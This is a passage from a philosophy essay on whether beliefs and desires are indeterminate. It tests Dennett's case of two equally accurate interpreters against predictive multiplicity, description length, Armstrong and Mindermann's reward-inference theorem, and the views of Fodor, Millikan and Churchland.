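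Dennett nevertheless considered the danger of radical indeterminacy "truly negligible in practice", according to *Intuition Pumps quotes by Daniel Dennett*. People are much more complicated than crosswords, and their bodies, surroundings and personal histories all constrain how we can interpret them. He wrote that when two interpretations threaten to tie, more facts about how the person behaves or is disposed to behave always settle which is better.

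Ella makes a limited number of choices in her life, but there is no limit to the situations she might have faced. If how she is disposed to behave in those situations also counts, even an edge of a tenth of a point is a definite advantage, and an exact tie would be a remarkable coincidence. Dennett could reply that the average difference has no definite value until somebody decides how much weight to give each kind of situation. Brown might do better on family matters and Jones on money, so the overall winner would depend on the weights. But then their wins would have a pattern, and an observer could trust Brown about family and Jones about money.

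### A thermostat with more to do

In *True Believers*, Dennett used a thermostat to explain why complicated systems have fewer good interpretations than simple ones. Suppose we credit a thermostat with half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. It has no concept of a room or a boiler, so Dennett replaced the words with letters. The thermostat can believe that A is too F or too G, and that if it wants A to be more F it should do K. The same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were attached to different equipment. Only its connection to a boiler and a temperature sensor gives us reason to say its beliefs are about heat.

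Even when we know what a thermostat controls, we have some choice about what to attribute to it. McCarthy attributed three beliefs to his: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot and that it is OK. He also considered attributing one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, and said it was unclear which set was better. Unlike Dennett, he denied that a thermostat has any opinion about whether the heat is on. The two men would presumably agree about everything the device will do, so their rival interpretations yield the same predictions.

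Dennett then imagined giving the thermostat more links to the world. With an eye it could see people shivering, and with an ear it could hear them complain. If it knew some geography and learned that it was in Winnipeg in December, it could conclude that it was probably somewhere cold. He also gave it tasks such as choosing the fuel, buying it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checking the weather stripping. Each addition makes the device harder to use for anything except heating a room. If someone moved it to a train, it would register the change. Eventually only one interpretation is left in practice, though Dennett insisted that more than one always remains in principle.

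People have far more of these links than a thermostat does. We can easily imagine a radically different world in which a thermostat would work just as before. A person would notice the difference unless the new world matched ours in everything she could detect. The philosopher Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment describes such a world, where what people call water has a different chemical composition.

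This is a good reason to think that Ella's thoughts are about football and chess rather than some other subject with the same structure. But Brown and Jones already agree about that. They disagree about what she wants, and on that question the extra tasks matter more than the eye and the ear. Dennett noted that as the thermostat becomes more versatile, each of its beliefs can follow from more of the others and serve as a premise in more reasoning. A desire to die should likewise affect many of Ella's other choices, and the more it affects, the more often Jones will be wrong. He could do as well as Brown only if the desire had unusually little effect on the rest of her life, if she formed it shortly before she acted on it, or if his own scheme explained its effects in some other way.

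### Equally accurate models of real people

Brown and Jones are invented, but statisticians often find equally accurate models that make different mistakes about real people. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. There are 142,506 ways to choose five of thirty measurements to predict an outcome, and many may do about equally well. In 2020 Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun proposed ways to measure how much such models disagree about individuals. Researchers call this disagreement predictive multiplicity.

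If two models each predict one of two outcomes and are each wrong about 10 per cent of people, they never disagree when they make exactly the same mistakes, and they disagree about 20 per cent of people when they share none. In the invented record, Brown and Jones are halfway between, disagreeing about 10 per cent of Ella's choices. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) states more generally that as long as a model makes errors, another could in principle make as many errors about different people.

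*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) compared different kinds of model on several medical tasks and found that models with statistically indistinguishable performance gave different predictions for individual patients. A patient's prediction could therefore depend on which model the hospital used, and some patients were more affected than others.

The disagreement can also be fairly mild. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) examines models that predict whether people will reoffend after release. It concludes that the number of distinct, equally good models matters less than how much their predictions overlap, and that the disagreement may be far less severe than a worst-case analysis suggests. It also proposes measuring how much disagreement remains among models that meet further requirements, such as not discriminating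 between groups. Lewis expected additional constraints to remove the disagreement between interpretations, and with statistical models one can check how much of it they remove.

These studies support Dennett's assumption that two predictors can be equally successful overall and fail in different cases, but not the further claim that nothing makes one of them right. When two models disagree about whether a patient has a disease, the case is one of underdetermination, since she either has it or does not. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* concludes that if equally good models give highly conflicting predictions for someone, they arguably cannot make a reliable prediction for that person. The bookmaker was in the same position when predicting whether Ella would kill herself.

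Many of these disagreements also reflect only small differences between the models. According to *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, predictions vary most near decision boundaries. If one model puts a person's risk at 52 per cent and another puts it at 48, a cut-off of 50 classifies her differently, though the models hardly differ. Similarly, Brown might think it slightly more likely than not that Ella will kill herself, and Jones slightly less likely. We could learn very little from that about whether her desires were indeterminate. Dennett needs a case in which their schemes strongly support opposite predictions.

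The medical study also found that models with higher capacity, which can represent more complicated relationships, disagreed less because they were more accurate. Two models that are each wrong about 1 per cent of patients can disagree about at most 2 per cent. Brown's and Jones's schemes could likewise disagree about fewer cases as they became more accurate. Dennett assumes that idealisation limits how accurate they can become.

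## Whether simplicity breaks the tie

Even if Brown's and Jones's schemes stayed equally accurate about Ella however long anyone watched her, one could still be simpler. Scientists often prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the data equally well, so someone might argue that the simpler scheme is right about what Ella really wants. But anyone can simplify a scheme by allowing more errors, so a fair comparison has to count errors too.

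### The price of a longer rule

Description length is the number of bits needed to state a rule plus the number needed to correct its errors. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, illustrates it with the string 0110111001101110. The rule "repeat 01 eight times" is short but gets ten digits wrong, while "repeat 01101111 twice" is longer and gets two wrong. If each digit in the repeated part and each correction takes one bit, the totals are 2 + 10 = 12 bits and 8 + 2 = 10 bits. Copying out the string takes 16 bits. Under the principle of minimum description length, we choose the rule with the lowest total, which here is the second.

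The example keeps things easy by ignoring the cost of saying where the errors are. The formula for the noisy dots included that cost. With it, a rule that takes *r* bits to state and is wrong a fraction *e* of the time describes *n* data points in about

*r* + *n* × *H*(*e*)

bits. Dennett gave no lengths for the two bettors' rules. Suppose Jones's takes 50 bits and is wrong 25 per cent of the time, and Brown's takes 500 bits and is wrong 5 per cent of the time.

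| Data points | Plain record (bits) | Jones's total (bits) | Brown's total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 456 | 643 |
| 860 | 860 | 748 | 746 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,673 | 1,073 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 8,163 | 3,364 |

Each new data point adds about 0.81 bits of corrections to Jones's total and about 0.29 to Brown's. Brown's rule is 450 bits longer, but his total grows by 0.52 bits less per data point, so it becomes the shorter one after about 860 data points and stays shorter. Anyone who judges by total length will then consider the rivalry settled in Brown's favor.

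The pattern was the same before and after the 860th data point, but until then there was too little data to justify the longer rule. On an account like Dennett's, a person's beliefs depend on the best interpretation of her. "Best" must mean best for everything she does, or her desires would change as an observer recorded more of her choices. At twenty choices a day, Ella makes 860 choices in about six weeks and about 584,000 in eighty years.

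### Speed, effort and the cost of mistakes

Dennett thought that speed, effort and the consequences of mistakes counted too. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes two ways of adding effort to the measure. One adds the logarithm of the time a calculation takes, so doubling the time adds one bit. If Brown's calculations take ten times as long as Jones's, that adds 3.3 bits to his total, and he needs about six more data points to overtake Jones. The other adds the running time itself. If the extra effort then adds more than 0.52 of a bit to each of Brown's predictions, he never overtakes Jones. The result depends on the weight given to effort, in bits, which will be low for an observer with a fast computer and high for one who has to decide quickly whether to duck. The data don't determine that weight, so Dennett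 was right that different observers can reasonably prefer different rules.

One rule could still be closer to the truth than the other. Engineers who use Newton's mechanics agree that Einstein's is more accurate. Dennett therefore needs a reason to think that convenience affects what a person believes, and not only how we should predict her behavior.

Dennett granted that a description of Ella's whole nervous system would predict some of what every interpretation treats as noise, but he thought it would be unbearably laborious to use. If the best description were simply the most accurate one, no description of her in terms of beliefs would be best, and on his view she would have no beliefs. So the standard for the best description has to penalise something besides error.

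But description length already does that. Suppose a theory of Ella's brain takes a billion bits to state and is wrong about only 1 per cent of her choices. Compared with a 500-bit rule that is wrong 5 per cent of the time, it would save about 0.21 of a bit per choice. Those savings would outweigh its extra length only after nearly five billion choices, and Ella makes 584,000. The figures are invented, but any such theory would be enormously long. We can therefore prefer a theory of her beliefs to a theory of her neurons, and Brown's rule to Jones's, by counting bits alone. Where two rules differ a good deal in accuracy, Dennett's appeal to convenience does not show that the choice between them is indeterminate.

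The rivalry over Ella is different because Brown and Jones are equally accurate, and in the invented record their schemes were equally long. Real schemes would almost never have exactly the same length. If Brown's took 110 bits and Jones's took 100, Jones's total would be ten bits shorter throughout Ella's life, and someone might conclude from this that she wanted to live.

Gładziejewski connects minimum description length with Bayesian inference, in which we start with a probability for each theory and revise it as data come in. If we halve a theory's starting probability for every bit it takes to state, a ten-bit difference gives Jones's scheme odds of 1,024 to 1, assuming that one of the two schemes is true. Dennett denies that either has to be. The odds also depend on the language in which we counted the bits.

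### Bits in which language?

Suppose Brown's scheme relies on the idea of despair and Jones's on the idea of stubbornness, and everything else in each scheme takes 92 bits. In a language with an 8-bit word for despair, where it takes 40 bits to define stubbornness, Brown's scheme takes 100 bits and Jones's takes 132. Another language has a short word for stubbornness and none for despair, which reverses the lengths, even though the men's claims about Ella are the same in both languages.

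Mathematicians limit this dependence with a concept called Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Write *K*₁(*x*) for the complexity of *x* in one programming language and *K*₂(*x*) for its complexity in another. The invariance theorem guarantees that for any two general-purpose languages there is a constant *c* such that, for every *x*,

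|*K*₁(*x*) − *K*₂(*x*)| ≤ *c*.

A program in the second language will run in the first if we put an interpreter in front of it, a program that carries out instructions written in the second language. The interpreter adds the same constant length whatever *x* is. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this constant can be as large as you like for a suitably chosen pair of languages.

Suppose each interpreter takes 10,000 bits. Changing languages could then lengthen one scheme by up to 10,000 bits and shorten the other by as much, changing the gap between them by up to 20,000. For the two bettors, this would only delay the result. Brown gains 0.52 of a bit with every data point, so after about 39,000 of them he would be ahead, and stay ahead, even in the least favourable language. With Ella, neither man gains on the other, so a lead of ten bits in one language may be a deficit in another,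 however much more behaviour they observe. The invariance theorem is therefore useful when one scheme is more accurate, but much less useful when the two are equally accurate, which is the case Dennett needed.

Perhaps some language is the right one to count in. We would want to rule out a language designed so that somebody's favourite interpretation is the single symbol 0, but Armstrong and Mindermann describe the question of what makes a language reasonable as a long-standing open problem. A language with short words for Lewis's natural properties would not separate Brown from Jones, just as naturalness didn't help Marta's friends. We could count in whatever code human brains use, since human beings do the interpreting. But then what Ella wanted would depend partly on how other people's brains store concepts, which is odd.

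There is also no general procedure for finding the shortest program, so a scheme that looks longer may have an undiscovered shorter version. According to Gładziejewski, description length is easier to work with because statisticians first fix a class of models and a code, and can then compute or approximate the total length. However, the choice of code is left to the statistician.

Even if we agreed about length, we would still need a reason to think that a shorter theory is more likely to be true. Daniel Herrmann used learning theory to argue that Occam algorithms, which look for short hypotheses, do not provide one, because algorithms that favour the most complex hypotheses could be just as efficient. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that he left out parts of the definition that make such rivals impossible. But they too describe Occam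 algorithms as a pragmatic basis for practical methods, rather than a failed attempt to justify a belief in simplicity. Dennett could accept that, since he thought we choose between patterns on practical grounds.

### The diner who always orders steak

Armstrong and Mindermann found a different problem with simplicity, which arises even when every interpretation fits all the behaviour perfectly. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, a set of methods by which a computer program tries to infer what someone wants from what she does. They assumed that the program already has her policy, a complete list of what she would do in every situation, including ones she will never be in, so observing her further would add nothing.

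An interpretation divides the policy in two. The reward function gives a number for how much she wants to take each action in each situation. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all her reasoning, including her mistakes and biases. If *p* is the planner, *R* the reward function and *π* the policy, the interpretation fits when

*p*(*R*) = *π*.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for every reward function *R* and every policy *π* there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = *π*. The proof is trivial, as they noted, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output *π*. So any desires are compatible with any behaviour, provided that we can attribute whatever reasoning we like.

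These artificial interpretations are very simple, so we can't dismiss them as too complicated. For example, a diner might always order steak when she could have lobster.

| Interpretation | Value of steak | Value of lobster | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational steak-lover | 1 | 0 | Takes the option she values most |
| Self-defeating steak-hater | −1 | 0 | Takes the option she values least |
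| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Orders steak whatever she values |

Suppose the shortest description of her whole policy, at dinner and everywhere else, takes 5,000 bits. Running the planner on the reward function in any interpretation that fits recovers this policy, and that takes one short instruction. So no interpretation that fits can be much shorter than 5,000 bits. But all three interpretations can also be built by adding very little to the policy. The creature of habit needs the instruction "do this regardless". The steak-lover needs "give 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, then take the highest". The steak-hater needs the steak-lover's instruction plus two minus signs. If 50 bits are enough for each addition, each interpretation takes at most 5,050 bits, which is close to the minimum. The proof assumes a language in which these instructions are short, as they are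 in ordinary programming languages.

Every interpretation, however sensible, also has a rival of almost the same length that fits the same behavior. Suppose the diner's friends say that she loves steak, worries about her heart and gives in to temptation too easily. A rival account reverses all her values and says that her planner pursues the opposite of whatever she values. The two reversals cancel out, so she does exactly the same things. We can't single out the rival as the account with the added reversals, because reversing it again gives back the original. Which of the two is slightly shorter depends on the language used to describe them.

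Gerald Massey's two translation manuals, which reversed assertion and denial, looked like a similar trick but turned out to credit the speaker with the same beliefs. The steak-lover and the steak-hater, by contrast, differ in more than notation. A host who wanted to please the diner would serve steak to the steak-lover and lobster to the steak-hater, and needn't worry about what to serve the creature of habit. If the diner became better at getting what she wants, the steak-lover would still order steak and the steak-hater would switch to lobster, while the creature of habit would have nothing to get better at.

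Teaching her to reason better and watching what she orders wouldn't settle whether she loves or hates steak, because the policy already includes what she would do after every possible lesson. If she keeps ordering steak, the interpreter who thinks she hates it can say that the lesson failed. If she switches to lobster, the one who thinks she loves steak can say that the teacher manipulated her. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss cases in which someone uses drugs or propaganda to change how a person acts. The person's new behaviour fits both the claim that she has new desires and pursues them rationally and the claim that she has her old desires and can no longer act on them. We need an interpretation to tell us what counts as better reasoning before we can say what someone would do if they reasoned better.

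These rivals all predict the same behaviour, so the theorem does not supply two interpreters like Brown and Jones. But it does suggest that when an interpreter dismisses something as noise, he has often already judged what the person wanted. Jones, for example, could say that Ella wanted to live and that her reasoning failed her that afternoon. If each man wrote all his misses into her planner in this way, both accounts would fit her whole record of 1,000 choices, in about 569 bits each. They would then disagree only about which of her acts expressed what she wanted and which were lapses. Neither man predicted those lapses, so this wouldn't improve his record.

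### Is the ordinary interpretation too complicated?

Armstrong and Mindermann also argued for the conjecture that any account of a person we would find reasonable is considerably longer than the artificial ones. A reasonable account has to state exactly how, and how much, the person is biased. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, and an account would have to say why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also differ between cultures, and a person may change hers when someone argues with her. Finally, people have long looked for a simple way to derive desires from behaviour without finding one.

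These arguments make it likely that a reasonable account is long, but they do not show that there is a much shorter way to generate the same behaviour, which the conjecture requires. People may behave as they do because they have certain wants and reason about them in a rough way. In that case, the shortest description of the diner's policy might consist of her wants and her reasoning, and the artificial interpretations would have to contain that description and add a little to it. The ordinary interpretation would then be about as short as any, but still not meaningfully shorter than its reversed twin, because that result does not depend on the conjecture.

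Counting the time a calculation takes does not help either, because the creature of habit never consults her values and so decides as quickly as anyone. Some people suggested to Armstrong and Mindermann that the planner and the reward function should be about equally complicated, which would exclude all three interpretations in the table. But we could interpret the diner as a creature of habit on weekdays and a steak-lover at weekends, and divide the complexity between planner and reward function however we liked.

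### Assumptions about how people reason

People often agree when they interpret one another. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation, about which desires are likely and what counts as reasoning reasonably well. They called these normative assumptions. The principle of charity is one, and it rules out the steak-hater because she always gets what she least wants. Davidson, Lewis and Dennett all relied on charity, and the theorem gives a good reason to think that simplicity alone cannot replace it.

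A follow-up essay, *preferences as an instinctive stance*, suggests that we find one way of dividing behaviour natural because we all evolved similar capacities for empathy. It also distinguishes two purposes that Dennett's intentional stance combines. We may treat someone as having desires to predict her behaviour or to find out what would satisfy her, and a division that works for the first purpose may not work for the second. The essay concludes that a person's preferences are an interpretation we choose, not a fact about her. That goes further than the theorem, which shows only that behaviour and simplicity do not determine preferences.

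Economists and computer scientists usually make a stronger assumption than charity. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey methods that infer people's preferences by assuming that they choose whatever maximizes their expected reward. The assumption can work very well. Google Maps learned which routes people prefer from 110 million trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

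Since real choices are never perfectly regular, these methods need an account of noise. A common formula makes the probability of choosing steak

*e*^(*s*/*σ*) ÷ (*e*^(*s*/*σ*) + *e*^(*l*/*σ*)),

where *s* and *l* are the values of steak and lobster and *σ* sets the amount of noise. If *s* is 2, *l* is 1 and *σ* is 1, the diner orders steak on 73 per cent of evenings. Rawat and Rust explain that the two fields read the formula differently. Economists assume that she always picks what she most wants, and that on the other evenings she has a passing craving the observer can't see. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers treat her as preferring to choose with some randomness. So even people who agree about the numbers can disagree about whether an unexpected lobster was something she wanted.

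Even when the planner is fixed, different reward functions can fit the same choices. Suppose Ella can leave for the sea today and arrive tomorrow, and she values tomorrow's pleasures at nine tenths of today's. One interpreter says that a day by the sea is worth 10 to her and the journey nothing, so the trip is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 when she sets out. Another says that setting out is worth 9 and the sea nothing. Both expect her to go if staying at home is worth 6 to her, and to stay if it is worth 12.

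This is an example of a general rule. Give every situation *s* any number Φ(*s*) you like, and let *β* be the factor by which she discounts the next period. Then add

Φ(*s*) − *β* × (the expected Φ of the next situation)

to the reward for each action. Over a lifetime the additions cancel, apart from Φ for the situation she started in, so every plan gains the same amount and her choices stay the same. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour alone never identifies rewards more precisely than this, however rich the data.

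Changing the circumstances can help tell the two interpretations apart. If half the trains to the sea start breaking down, the first interpreter values the trip at 4.5 and expects Ella to stay at home, while the second still expects her to set out. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a related 2016 result by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh. If we could watch a perfectly rational person in environments covering every way her actions might lead to results, we would learn her rewards, except for the zero point and the size of the unit, which are arbitrary, as they are on a temperature scale. But the result assumes that she is rational. An interpreter who is free to choose the planner can still interpret the diner as hating steak, whatever restaurant we observe her in.

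Observing only one fixed arrangement also limits what researchers can learn. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers games in which one player responds to another. In some of these games, an observer who sees only one fixed strategy and the best response to it cannot be sure of learning enough about the responding player's rewards, however many observations she makes. The paper does not try to recover the exact rewards, only ones that lead to roughly the same responses. Those are enough for prediction, but they may not be what the player wants.

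Other researchers have tried to relax the assumption of rationality without abandoning it. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes two approaches. Some researchers add known biases to the planner by hand, such as a weakness for immediate pleasures, while others try to learn the planner from data. The second approach does not by itself answer the theorem, because a program can only learn someone's biases if it has some information about which of her choices were mistakes. One system that Armstrong and Mindermann thought promising starts by assuming that people are nearly rational and then adjusts to fit what they do. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that a 2019 experiment, which learned the planner and the rewards in separate steps, found significant practical difficulties with the approach.

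All these methods assume that the observer knows or can estimate what the person believes about her surroundings. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) assumes perfect rationality and lets the beliefs vary along with the goal. In its mathematical version of Dennett's stance, an interpretation specifies an environment that the system takes itself to be in and an event that counts as success. The interpretation fits if the system's behaviour makes success as likely as possible. The paper proves that every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial. For example, any behaviour is ideal in an environment where success is certain whatever the system does. Most systems have many interpretations, which McGregor and colleagues regard as a strength of the theory. So even if we assume that someone is perfectly rational, we can't determine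 what she wants without knowing what she believes, as in the umbrella problem.

None of these assumptions helps much with Ella. They exclude interpretations on which a person systematically defeats herself or lives in an imaginary world, but Brown and Jones both describe Ella as mostly rational and mostly right about her surroundings, with a few lapses.

Armstrong and Mindermann suggested looking beyond behaviour to the calculation that produces it. Suppose Alice is playing poker against Bob, has a strong hand, and calls his bet. She may want to win his money, and have worked out from the cards that he probably has the weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confident manner that he has the stronger one. Her call fits both accounts, but the calculation behind it differs, so someone who could inspect that calculation might be able to tell what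 she wanted. The inspector would first have to know which part of it stood for the cards and which for Bob's manner, and in a human that means knowing what her brain states represent.

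## Whether brain science or a wider theory breaks the tie

Alice's poker call fitted two accounts of what she wanted, but an inspector who could follow the calculation behind it might have found out which was correct. Similarly, a wider theory, about Ella's brain or about people in general, might imply either Brown's or Jones's scheme and rule out the other.

A wider theory once broke a tie in astronomy. In the 1580s Tycho Brahe proposed that the other planets circle the sun while the sun circles the earth. Seen from the earth, the planets move the same way in his system as in Copernicus's, so nobody could choose between the two by watching the planets. Newton's mechanics, which explained the motions of planets, moons and falling bodies together, later gave a reason to prefer Copernicus's system: under its laws, a massive sun could not circle a much lighter earth.

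Whether a wider theory could break the tie over Brown or Jones depends on what the theory takes beliefs and desires to be. Jerry Fodor thought they were structures in the brain, and the American philosopher Ruth Millikan thinks evolution and learning fix what they are about. Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to do without them.

### Sentences in the brain

Fodor's hypothesis is that people think in a mental language. Crane, in *The Language of Thought*, explains that its defenders mean this literally. They hold that anyone who has a belief or desire with a certain content has a sentence with that content "written" in her head. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, thinking on this view is a computation in which the brain operates on these sentences based on their form. Believing that it is raining and wanting it to rain involve the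 same mental sentence, which the brain uses in different ways.

If Fodor is right, a fact about Ella's brain could break the tie. Brown is right if her brain contains a sentence meaning that she dies and uses it the way it uses the sentences that express her other desires. If it contains no such sentence, he is wrong, however many of her choices he predicted. Dennett imagined reading these sentences with a "syntactoscope", an instrument that detects the form of symbols in the brain.

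One of Fodor's arguments starts from the fact that people who understand "John loves Mary" also understand "Mary loves John". As *Some Remarks on Jerry Fodor's Arguments for a Language of Thought* presents the argument, people understand both because sentences have parts that we can recombine. If our ability to think is systematic in the same way, thoughts must have parts too.

That is a good reason to think that thoughts have structure, but it does not show that every belief we can correctly attribute has its own sentence in the brain. Years before he wrote about Ella, Dennett described a chess computer that always tried to get its queen out early, although its program contained no such instruction. He thought we could correctly attribute to the computer the belief that it should do this. Ella has the same belief about her queen, and a search of her brain might not find it written there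 either. Her wish to die could be similar, a steady tendency that results from many other states, none of which has the content that she dies. Fodor would then have to say that she had no such wish, or had it only in a looser sense.

Dennett's main reply was that behaviour can be orderly without an inner process with the same order. He illustrated this with his second set of dot frames, in which edges emerged from scattered dots. He also cited Elizabeth Anscombe, who thought that Aristotle's account of practical reasoning would usually be absurd as a description of what goes on in people's minds. A thirsty man need not tell himself that he wants water and that there is water in the kitchen. She still found the account interesting because it describes an order present whenever people act intentionally.

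Dennett also liked Churchland's idea that what someone says about her state of mind is a one-dimensional projection of something with four or five dimensions. A cylinder can cast a round or a rectangular shadow, depending on where the light is, but neither shadow is inside the cylinder. If Ella's wish to die is like a shadow, there may be no matching sentence for the syntactoscope to detect.

These replies show that the tie could remain even if we knew everything about Ella's brain. Whether it would remain is an empirical question about how her brain works.

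Even if neuroscientists found the sentences, they would have to translate them. Suppose they found a string of symbols in the part of Ella's brain that stores desires, and Brown read it as "I die" while Jones read it as "I rest". This is Quine's problem again, with brain symbols in place of foreign speech. Brown and Jones would have more evidence than Quine's translator, though, because they could see what activates each symbol and what it affects. Fodor proposed, roughly, that a symbol represents whatever normally causes it. That works well for a symbol that cows activate. Ella's own death has never caused any of her thoughts, but other people's deaths have, so she could combine a symbol for dying with one for herself.

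### The last few seconds

Someone who rejects mental sentences might still think that Ella's brain would show Brown to be right just before she died. Dennett agreed that the evidence would swing sharply towards Brown in the last few seconds, or few hundred milliseconds, and that somebody who had studied her in enough detail might have predicted it earlier. But this would have meant giving up the intentional stance and studying her design or physical workings at a level of detail that both men had agreed to treat as noise.

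He added that every wrong prediction is likely to have warning signs of this kind. Suppose a scanner could show, half a second in advance, what Ella was about to say to a waiter. If Brown expected her to order steak and she was about to order lobster, the scan would support Jones. If a scan half a second beforehand refuted Jones about the suicide, it would also refute Brown about the dinner. Each man is wrong about 100 choices in the invented record, so each would be refuted 100 times.

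Dennett seems to be right about a signal on its way to Ella's hand, which only reveals what she will do slightly before she does it. He also held that predictions from physics override predictions from beliefs and desires. Physics may therefore override Jones's prediction that Ella will live, but this does not establish Brown's claim that she wanted to die, because physics does not describe desires.

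A scan could reveal more than that. Suppose it showed a pattern of activity that began in March, recurred whenever Ella thought about the future, and affected whether she renewed her lease. Neither man knew about this pattern, and both had good practical reasons not to look for it, but it can still bear on which of them was right. Similarly, a doctor may diagnose a patient from her symptoms because a blood test is too slow, but the test can still show that the diagnosis was wrong.

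Dennett would say that a desire, unlike a virus, is a pattern in what a person does rather than a thing inside them. Fodor rejects this view. Dennett's reply about the last moments is a good defence of Jones for someone who already accepts the view, but it gives Fodor no reason to accept it.

### What evolution designed

In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan shares Dennett's interest in natural selection but draws a different conclusion from it. Dennett thought we have to interpret evolution's "purposes" much as we interpret people's, so some freedom of interpretation always remains. Millikan thinks design comes first. Because we know what a smoke alarm is for, we can predict that it will sound when there is smoke, without knowing what is inside it. On her view, when we attribute beliefs and desires to people, we are guessing at the effects of another kind of design.

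She argues for this by asking why we expect someone who has behaved rationally so far to continue. Suppose we can see one corner of a sheet of paper, and the ink marks on it resemble the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. We would expect the rest of the sheet to match the rest of Stockholm only if we thought somebody had drawn a map. In the same way, a few sensible actions are evidence of more to come only if something has designed the creature to act sensibly. In animals, that is natural selection or something it designed, such as a capacity to learn.

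What a mental state represents then depends on what selection or learning shaped it to do. We may never find out what that was, but as Millikan puts it, "Indeterminate evidence for history is not indeterminate history." If so, Brown and Jones's disagreement is a case of underdetermination, because there is a fact about what Ella's states were shaped to do, even if no one can discover it.

Evolution did not select anyone for wanting lobster in a restaurant, but this is not a serious problem for the theory. Millikan points out that her digestive system was designed to digest chips and chocolate mousse, among other things, although natural selection did not favour those abilities separately. Similarly, a general system for forming desires could give Ella a definite desire for something new.

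Millikan allows that some contents are indeterminate. When a frog flicks its tongue at a fly, its visual signal might represent a fly, or food, or certain proteins, and she doubts that any principle would settle which. A perceptual signal's content might also be equivocal, if the signal evolved to serve two purposes that need slightly different information. But she thinks these problems are local. Quine's translators could change their translation of one word and compensate by changing others. Natural selection has no beliefs or inferences, so an interpreter of its "purposes" cannot compensate in this way.

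Millikan's theory is less helpful with Ella than this suggests. She holds that people's mental states represent what they were designed to represent when the systems that produce them are working as designed, in the conditions those systems need. It is doubtful that a system for forming desires is working as designed when it produces a wish to die. Millikan accepts that a state produced by damage or in unsuitable conditions may have an equivocal content, or none at all, though she thinks there is a definite fact about which states are like this. The theory therefore leaves open whether Ella wanted to die, did not want to die, or was in a state with no definite content. In the last case, neither man's account of her state would be right.

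Millikan also casts doubt on the idea that whoever predicts a person best knows what that person wants. In her example, a man called William regularly belittles the accomplishments of people he hopes to impress. We can reliably predict that he will insult them, but he does not intend to. Ella might likewise put herself in danger in a predictable way. Brown might have predicted this well by assuming that she wished to die, but that success would not show that she did.

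### A science without beliefs

Fodor and Millikan both expected a wider theory to preserve beliefs and desires, but Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, argued that it might eliminate them. He treated our everyday talk of beliefs and desires as a theory. One of its laws is that anyone who hopes for something and learns that it has happened is pleased. Its structure is like that of physics. "Has a mass of 5 kilograms" describes an object with a number, and "believes that it is raining" describes a person with a proposition. Both theories have laws that depend on how these numbers or propositions are related. Churchland argued that our everyday theory, like any other, could be false, and he thought it probably was.

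Churchland argued that folk psychology, our everyday way of explaining people by their beliefs and desires, explains little about sleep, memory, mental illness, how infants learn, or how someone catches a ball on the run. We are hardly better at explaining people with it than Sophocles was, and we now use it to explain less, since people once applied it to the wind and the sea. It is also separate from the combined account of human beings emerging from physics, chemistry, evolutionary theory and neuroscience. Churchland thought it possible but unlikely that beliefs would have a place in neuroscience.

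If he is right, the larger theory breaks the tie by ruling out both schemes. Alchemists explained the properties of metals by spirits they called mercury and sulphur. Two alchemists might have disagreed about which spirit was stronger in a piece of ore, but modern chemistry did not show that either was right. Similarly, neuroscientists with a completed theory would have no reason to say whether Ella wanted to die.

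Churchland knew of Dennett's view that people are roughly rational apart from occasional lapses due to noise, and he distrusted such defences. He imagined an alchemist who no longer believes in spirits and says that "ensouled by mercury" just means being disposed to shine, to melt when heated, and so on. The alchemist can then claim to be describing an abstract pattern that chemistry leaves untouched. Churchland thought a similar defence could protect almost any bad theory.

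Dennett has a better answer than the alchemist, because on his account a pattern has to describe the data in fewer bits than a full listing would take. Churchland himself says the average person predicts others with remarkable success, but he thought the alchemists' control over materials came more from skills learned as apprentices than from their theory. Dennett granted that neuroscience might one day provide a pattern so much better that everyone would adopt it. He regarded that prediction as a hunch, and offered to discuss odds with anyone who wanted to bet on it.

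Many of the failures on Churchland's list also have little to do with Ella, since nobody expected her beliefs and desires to explain how she catches a ball. Mental illness is more relevant. Suppose she killed herself during a severe depression, and neuroscientists could explain her death without mentioning anything she believed or wanted. Brain science could then support Jones, who classified her death as an event that her beliefs and desires do not explain, even though his prediction was wrong.

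### Two disputes about processes in the head

Psychologists have had to choose between theories that fit the same behaviour. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of objects made from blocks, and asked whether the objects had the same shape or were mirror images. When the shapes matched, people took about a second if the objects were at the same angle. They took longer the further one had been turned, up to more than four seconds at 180 degrees. They seemed to be rotating a mental image at about 60 degrees a second. Other psychologists thought the mind stored descriptions instead of pictures.

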